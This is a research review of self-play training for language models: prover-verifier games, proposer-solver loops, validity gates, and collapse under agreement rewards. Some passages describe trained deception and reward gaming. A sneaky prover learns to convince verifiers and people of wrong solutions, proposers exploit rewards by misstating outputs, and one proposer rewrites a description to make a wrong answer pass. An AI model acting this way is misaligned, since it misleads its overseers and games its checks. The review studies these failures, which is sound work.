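Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted the game to school mathematics, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. One model plays two provers under different prompts. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write wrong ones that do. The verifier is a separate and usually much smaller model, which learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. The prover's reward is

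$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it doesn't}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

The helpful prover is meant to write correct solutions and the sneaky prover wrong ones. When the helpful prover writes a solution that scores 0.5 above average, it earns 0.5 if the solution is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. A correct solution that scores below average earns −1, which is less than the −0.5 for the convincing wrong solution, so this reward puts being convincing ahead of being correct.

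Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different writing styles, which could have let the verifier use style to tell right solutions from wrong ones without learning to check the mathematics. If so, the roles formed something close to a degenerate convention, even though the sneaky prover was trained to deceive the verifier.

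The main version of the prover–verifier game made solutions easier for people to check than training for correct answers alone did. That training had produced high accuracy, but the solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged them less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's. Over several rounds of the game, the helpful prover became more accurate, and its solutions ended up as easy to judge as the starting model's.

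The contractors had no part in the training, so they tested the result much as a partner from a separate run tests a convention in Other-Play. A private code between prover and verifier wouldn't have helped them. The training design also made such a code less likely, because both models restarted from their original weights in every round. The researchers changed only the verifier's training examples between rounds, by adding solutions from earlier provers.

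People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. This suggests that the game also makes the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, though the result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

Training the helpful prover to write readable solutions made it less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. It reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. Its accuracy tended to fall at the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky prover.

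The game worked less well when the verifier was as large as the prover. The verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a similar model, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. This result is discouraging for self-play, where the prover and verifier would be the same network. The game also needs known correct answers, both to train the verifier and to decide which solutions suit which role.

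In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the prover's work. They trained Llama-2-7B to solve problems, then froze it. A second copy, the translator, learned to rewrite the frozen model's solutions so that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check them. A sneaky translator learned to write convincing arguments for wrong answers.

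The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on test problems. Accuracy was 57.0% for the solver and 56.9% after translation. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%, but it couldn't reason before writing its solution, which they admit may explain part of its low score. They ran no test with human readers, so they didn't show that people find the translated solutions easier to check.

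### Opposed on difficulty, agreed on validity

Cooperation can also control which problems enter training. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained one network to write and answer questions using a search engine. The proposer starts from a known answer, such as Castle Drogo, searches for facts that lead to it, and then writes a question. For Castle Drogo, it asked which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who worked with Gertrude Jekyll on the garden at Hestercombe House.

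The solver first has to answer the question without searching, using the documents that the proposer found mixed with a few unrelated ones. If its answer is wrong, the system discards the question. If it is right, the solver tries the question several more times without those documents, using its own searches. The solver gets a reward of 1 for each correct attempt, and the proposer's reward is the share of attempts that failed. The proposer therefore gets no reward for a question that has no answer or one that the solver always gets right.

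Lu and colleagues compared the full method with versions that trained only one role, to see whether both needed training. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven question sets. Three contain mostly single-fact questions, and four contain questions that require several steps.

| Training | Single-fact questions | Multi-step questions | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
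| None | 48.2% | 36.5% | 41.5% |
| Solver only | 53.3% | 37.4% | 44.2% |
| Proposer only | 57.3% | 30.0% | 41.7% |
| Both roles | 60.0% | 41.6% | 49.5% |
| Both roles, no validity check | 49.5% | 36.7% | 42.2% |

Training both roles added 8.0 points, compared with 2.7 and 0.2 points from training them one at a time. When only the solver was trained, its reward soon levelled off near 0.9, and its accuracy on two of the test sets rose and then fell. When only the proposer was trained, answers to single-fact questions improved even though the model wasn't trained to answer questions. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to use the search engine better as proposer and carrying that skill over to the solver role.

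The validity check mattered about as much as training both roles. Without it, opposed rewards improved the model by less than a point. The full method improved the larger models less, by 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version and 3.4 points for the 32-billion-parameter one.

The proposer can still get an ambiguous question past the check. One of its questions was "Temptations singer", with Otis Williams as the attached answer. The Temptations have had many singers, but Williams featured prominently in the proposer's documents, so a solver with those documents could give the expected answer. When the solver searched for itself, it answered David Ruffin in one attempt and Otis Williams in another. The question had a definite answer only for roles that shared documents, a small example of a convention between roles. Lu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

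They added the unrelated documents to make such questions harder to pass. Four extra documents gave the best results, but the evidence for that number is weak. On multi-step questions, accuracy was 38.2% with no extra documents, 36.9% with one, 41.6% with four and 35.9% with seven, which shows no steady trend.

A small change to the proposer's reward stopped it from learning to write valid questions. In Lu and colleagues' usual setup, an invalid question earns 0, and the share of valid questions rose from almost none to about half during training. When they used a penalty of 0.1 instead, that share fell towards zero. The solver's reward kept rising because the solver was practising on an old stock of questions. SPICE uses the same penalty and still improved its models, so the penalty can't be the whole cause. A likely factor is that Lu and colleagues trained the proposer on each question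 separately, without comparing it with others in a group. When nearly every question is invalid, such training mostly lowers the probability of whatever the proposer just wrote, which makes its output more random.

Lu and colleagues take their target answers from public training sets, although they describe the method as needing no supervision. The check therefore compares the solver's answer with one that neither role produced, rather than only testing whether the two roles agree. The table compares the main reward designs and the outside evidence each uses.

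| Reward | Design | What each role gains from | Typical failure | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Generator and critic | Generator: the judge accepts its answer. Critic: the judge rejects it. | Long or spurious objections win | A separate judge without reference answers |
| Opposed | Proposer and solver, general instructions | Solver: high scores for its answers. Proposer: low ones. | Impossible or nonsensical instructions | A separate reward model |
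| Shared | Self-consistency | Every answer: matching the most common one. | The same answer to every question | None |
| Mixed | R-Zero | Solver: matching its most common answer. Proposer: an even split between that answer and others. | Ambiguous questions with wrong labels | None |
| Mixed | Self-Guided Self-Play | Solver: valid proofs. Proposer: relevant theorems that are hard to prove. | Needlessly complicated theorems if nothing rates their quality | A proof checker |
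| Mixed | Prover–verifier game | Verifier: telling right from wrong. Helpful prover: convincing correct solutions. Sneaky prover: convincing wrong ones. | Lower accuracy in exchange for readable solutions | True answers |
| Mixed | Search Self-Play | Solver: correct answers. Proposer: valid questions that the solver gets wrong. | Questions that are clear only with the proposer's documents | Known target answers and retrieved documents |

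## Whether checking one role protects the other

The validity check in *Search Self-play* applied only to the proposer's questions, yet without it the solver lost nearly all its gains. This suggests that a reliable check on one role might protect the other. Pu and colleagues tested this by turning the problem check and the answer check on and off separately.

### Seven runs of one loop

In Pu and colleagues' loop, Qwen3-4B-Base writes Python programs as proposer and predicts their output as solver. The proposer also gives a predicted output with each program. *Absolute Zero* always runs a proposed program before training on it, but Pu and colleagues made that step optional.

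The solver is rewarded either for matching the real output (the grounded reward) or for agreement (the self-consistency reward). The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails. With a grounded proposer, the solver passes by matching the real output, while with an ungrounded proposer, it passes by matching the output the proposer stated, even if that output is wrong.

The data gate tests whether a program prints the same output when run twice, but a program that prints heads or tails at random would pass half the time. With the gate off, the system accepts any response it can parse.

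The table shows final accuracy on output prediction. The last column is for a second, simpler task. Before training, the model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the simpler task.

| Gate | Proposer | Solver's reward | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Ungrounded | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
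| Off | Grounded | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In the Python runs, checking the problems was enough to protect the solver even when nobody checked its answers, but checking the answers didn't protect it from unchecked problems. In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues overstate this result by describing collapse as the default when either check fails.

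In the two gated runs that rewarded agreement, the gate guaranteed that a correct output existed, but the solver's reward never used it. Accuracy still rose from 14% to 67%, four points less than with a grounded reward. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on correct labels, perhaps because the base model could already work out many outputs but answered inconsistently or in the wrong format.

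Pu and colleagues report one result for each combination and did not report repeats with other random seeds. The contrast between 67% and less than 1% is too large and too regular to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

### Two routes to collapse

Pu and colleagues rewarded the solver when its answers agreed with each other, and tracked how far this reward exceeded its true accuracy. This difference is like a judge–truth gap with agreement as the judge. Without the gate, it reached nearly 100 percentage points within about 200 steps, meaning the solver's answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost never right. With the gate, it stayed near zero.

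A solver with a grounded reward can't gain from shared mistakes, but it needs problems with a fixed answer. Without a check for this, the proposer wrote programs whose output could change from run to run. For example, a program that turns a set of words into a list can print them in a different order each time. The solver's prediction is then compared with one arbitrary output, so a match doesn't show whether the solver understood the program.

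This explains why the solver stopped learning, but not why it fell from 14% to below 1%. An uninformative reward might have left it where it started. One possible cause is that GRPO strongly reinforces lucky guesses. If only one of 16 answers happens to match an unpredictable output, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87. Another possible cause is that the roles share weights, so updates to the proposer keep changing the solver even when the solver's own reward is uninformative. The experiments don't separate these causes.

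To tell the two routes apart, Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) gives 5 when $x=2$ and $y=-5$. The language has no random numbers or decimals, so the result is the same every time, and the model can't have seen the language in its original training. The gate accepts an expression only if it has a value for all 25 combinations of $x$ and $y$ from −2 to 2, which rules out most divisions by zero.

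This language makes every output definite, which is part of what the gate does. The ungated solvers with a grounded reward now stayed close to the untrained model's score, while those rewarded for agreement still fell well below it. So unpredictable outputs seem to have caused the grounded-reward solvers to collapse on Python, but solvers rewarded for agreement can collapse without them.

The evidence that the gate helps a model learn is weaker for the simple language. Each score comes from 150 expressions, so it has a sampling margin of error of about eight points. The gated runs gained seven to ten points, which is close to that margin. The falls to 38% and 18% are much too large to be sampling error.

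### Why a grounded proposer sped up the collapse

Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed in fewer steps with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to grounded proposers writing cleaner programs, since a solver's answers most easily converge on the same mistake when the programs are clean.

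Several of the paper's own results and definitions fit this explanation poorly. The same pairing of proposer and solver reached 67% with the gate on, even though the gate admits only clean programs and should make things worse if those were the danger. According to the paper's introduction, agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which is the opposite of what this explanation implies. In the simple language, the solver paired with the grounded proposer ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the other solver.

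The proposer's reward doesn't favour unambiguous programs. Under Pu and colleagues' formula, a program that prints something different every time earns the proposer close to the maximum, because the solver nearly always fails. They blamed ambiguous programs from the proposer for the collapse that occurred when the solver also had a grounded reward.

The formula suggests a different explanation. An ungrounded proposer can earn full reward from an easy, sound program by misstating its output. Suppose the program prints 3 + 4 and the proposer claims the result is 9. If all eight of the solver's attempts give 7, the pass rate is zero and the proposer earns 1. A grounded proposer can't do this, so it has to find programs that the solver actually gets wrong, and programs with no fixed output are an easy choice. The grounded proposer would then speed up the collapse by writing worse programs, not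 cleaner ones. This would also fit the results in the simple language, where every program has a fixed output and the grounded proposer did less damage.

Nobody has tested that explanation. Pu and colleagues cite the speed of the two collapses as evidence for theirs, so comparing the programs written in each run directly would help to decide between the two explanations.

Shared weights complicate both explanations, because the proposer's updates also change the solver. Chae and colleagues found that when they stopped updating the proposer in *Absolute Zero*, with its program check still in place, a 3-billion-parameter model's output lost variety more slowly. They suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared network. Repeating the ungated runs with separate networks would show how much of the damage comes from the proposer's problems and how much from the shared weights.

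### How much leakage the loop tolerates

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky gate, which admits every program that passes the check and admits those that fail with probability $\varepsilon$. They tried seven values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, with an ungrounded proposer and a solver rewarded for agreement.

At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 16 to 44 points, while accuracy on held-out output-prediction problems hardly changed, going from 67.4% to 66.8%. Held-out accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20% but only 0.4% at 40%.

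A leak rate of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of the training problems are faulty. If a share $f$ of the proposals fail the check, the faulty share of what gets in is

$$\frac{\varepsilon f}{1-f+\varepsilon f}$$

| Leak rate | Faulty share if half the proposals fail | Faulty share if nine in ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 31% |
| 20% | 17% | 64% |
| 40% | 29% | 78% |

The loop can therefore make a leak worse even if the gate doesn't change. If training on faulty programs makes the proposer write more of them, $f$ rises and so does the faulty share. Pu and colleagues propose a similar feedback loop to explain why collapse came so early. They contrast it with a theorem by Rad and colleagues on training with noisy answer-checking, which predicts harm only once the checker is worse than random. But the theorem concerns errors in grading answers to a fixed set of tasks, so it doesn't closely match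 a filter on problems.

Part of the early warning at 5% may come from how the gap is measured. A program with no definite output has no correct answer, so any agreement on it widens the gap. If a third of the training problems were programs like this and the solver's answers to them always agreed, the gap would rise from 16 to 44 points even if the solver did as well as before on the other problems. A developer could still use the measure to detect contaminated data, but a wider gap would not necessarily mean that the solver had become worse.

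The collapse showed up only at a higher leak rate in a benchmark average over several kinds of task. At a leak rate of 40%, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, but the average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. The average fell below that value only at a leak rate of 70%.

Pu and colleagues also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a 5% leak, to test whether leaks do harm only early in training. Accuracy at step 450 was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% under a strict gate throughout. They conclude that loosening the gate is harmful even after training has stabilized. But the same leak from the first step had left accuracy at 66.8%, and they don't explain why a late leak should do so much more damage than one present from the start. Chance differences between runs are a plausible reason. If so, the safe leak rate is much less certain than it appears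 from the curve.

### Running out of new problems

A strict gate prevented collapse, but learning still slowed and then stopped. The solver improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 as it revisited stored problems. Late in training, only 0.7% of the proposer's output entered the pool, which is about one new problem per step out of 128 proposals.

Loosening the gate didn't raise the share of usable proposals, which stayed flat at leak rates up to 20%. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of usable proposals to a requirement that problems suit the solver's current ability, although their formal definition of the gate doesn't include that requirement. If they are right, the proposer kept writing problems that taught the solver little, as Bailey and colleagues' frozen proposer did. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside the loop, which would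 weaken the claim that the loop can make its own curriculum.

### Collapse on valid problems

Pu and colleagues say a strict gate is sufficient for stability. But Shafayat and colleagues had already seen a model collapse when rewarded for agreement on existing competition problems. Those problems all had definite answers, so filtering out unsound problems would not have prevented the collapse.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied that kind of collapse in detail. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the "unsupervised" version does without reference answers.) They locate the cause in the model's confidence before training. Suppose the model gives its most common answer with probability $p$, and that answer earns a reward of 1. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible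 update gives a new probability $p'$ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training steps move in the same direction, but only part of the way. As long as the most common answer stays the same, the model ends up giving it every time, whether or not it is correct.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became surer of the answer it had started with, right or wrong. Consistent with this, *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) concludes that methods that make a model try more varied answers can keep more correct answers among those it tries, but don't correct a wrong majority or repair a model that has collapsed.

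On the full collection of about 17,000 problems, majority-vote training at first matched training on true answers and then collapsed. When He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts, nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The outcome also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's reward stopped tracking correctness by step 40, while more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on reasoning.

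Pu and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary. In their view, the model's prior confidence determines which wrong pattern it would fall into, and the gate determines whether it does. The results of He and colleagues show that a model can fall into one even without faulty problems. The gated runs may have been too short to test whether this happens with the gate in place. They stopped at 700 steps of eight problems each, or 5,600 problem attempts, counting each group of answers to a problem as one attempt. The most stable run by He and colleagues went through its collection about four times before collapsing, or roughly 68,000 attempts. The gate clearly delayed the collapse, since ungated runs failed within about 200 steps, but these experiments don't show that it prevents one.

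Training on wrong majority answers does not always do harm, either. When He and colleagues trained a model on only 32 problems, nearly all with a wrong majority answer, its scores on other competition problems still rose. Training remained stable for 600 steps on sets of up to 128 problems, but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally.

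To avoid this problem, He and colleagues recommend rewards computed outside the model, for example by compilers and proof checkers. In their own trial, however, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters solved Countdown puzzles and checked their own solutions under a second prompt. The reward became less accurate around step 200 and then recovered, and the models kept improving. But the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. Simonds and colleagues had also found that results on these puzzles were sensitive to the checking prompt.

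### Errors that running a program can't catch

The gate runs code, so it provides evidence from outside the model. The gated runs that rewarded agreement therefore weren't closed loops, even though the solver was never given a correct output. Running a program shows whether it has a stable output and what that output is, but not whether the program matches its description.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, come closest to an independent test of the loop. They used the same base model and the same kind of task, but instead of using reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on its answers that matched an answer key. They varied where the key came from, but every version of their loop kept only programs that ran and printed one line.

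One part of the study tracked mistakes the model already made about Python. Python rounds 54.5 to 54, because it rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, but the model usually gave 55. It made this mistake 61–62% of the time at the start, and the table shows the rate after three rounds.

| Answer key | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| The program's real output | 4% | 4% |
| The proposer's stated output, kept only if the real output agrees | 16% | 19% |
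| The proposer's stated output, unchecked | 67% | 42% |
| Real output, but no problems that expose the mistake | 37% | 56% |

Even when the programs were guaranteed to be sound, the source of the labels made a large difference to this mistake. Pu and colleagues' average scores were only four points apart, but they could hide differences of this kind.

In another part of the study, Chauhan and colleagues first trained the model to misread "at most 7" as "less than 7". The proposer then wrote a description and a matching program, and the solver saw only the description and the input. For the list 3, 7, 9, the program counts one number that is at most 7 instead of two. It runs without error and prints the same wrong count every time, so it would pass Pu and colleagues' gate. The researchers audited 1,302 problems for this error, and the program produced the misread answer in all of them. Training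 on such answer keys never raised the share of correct answers above 3%.

When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs for the key, that share rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. This is a best case, because the researchers knew which model was free of the error. A developer who doesn't know what the errors are can't choose a second model that way.

A correct answer key didn't help much with a mistake that the model made nearly every time. The loop trained only on problems that the solver got right in one to seven of eight attempts, a common way to select problems of suitable difficulty. The model had also learned to count positions from zero, and took "the second smallest" to mean the third. It almost never answered such problems correctly, so the filter discarded nearly all of them. After six rounds in one run, it still made the mistake 96% of the time.

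The proposer also limited what the loop could correct. After learning the right meaning of "at most", the model began to count too many numbers when the limit wasn't in the list. In the longest run, it answered 88% of the original test cases correctly, but its score on lists without the limit fell from 37 to 23 out of 50. Training had included almost no such lists. When the researchers asked the proposer for them, it wrote none in 2,061 attempts. Instead, it sometimes changed the description to say that the limit "itself does not count", which made the answer from misreading "at most" correct. Checking the answers can't catch this, because the answer matches the changed description.

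### Gates for problems that no program can run

Some researchers extend the gate to new kinds of problem by turning them into computation. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains a model on questions about videos generated by programs, and uses the record of each program's run to check whether a question is valid and what its answer is. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a mathematical solver check each proposed optimization problem before it enters training. These gates offer the same kind of protection as running Python, and they also fail to detect a description that doesn't match the program.

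Documents provide a looser check. In *WIST* (2026), one model writes questions from web pages and answers them without seeing the pages, and a set of rules removes questions that are malformed or can't be verified. Such rules can catch a missing answer but are less likely to catch a question based on a misreading of the page.

Other systems use a model as the gate. *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) prompts a validator to score each question from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 for contradictory or unsolvable questions and 8 to 10 for clear, feasible ones. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) adds an independent verifier alongside the proposer and solver. It uses symbolic computation where possible and a less exact "soft" verifier for general mathematics.

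A gate of this kind will leak some invalid questions. By round ten, R-Quest's solver let through about 14% of invalid questions and 60% of valid ones, so an invalid question was 23% as likely to get in as a valid one. In Pu and colleagues' Python experiment, that ratio would fall between the highest leak rate that did little harm and the lowest that destroyed accuracy. R-Quest still remained stable for ten rounds, but it used different problems and rewards, so the thresholds from the Python experiment may not apply to it.

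Pu and colleagues admitted faulty programs at random, so the proposer couldn't learn which faults would get through, but a model used as a gate makes systematic mistakes. Zhou found that training against a judge without reference answers produces errors that the judge is more likely to accept. A proposer rewarded for hard problems could similarly learn to write faulty ones that look sound. The leak rate measured before training would then understate the later rate.
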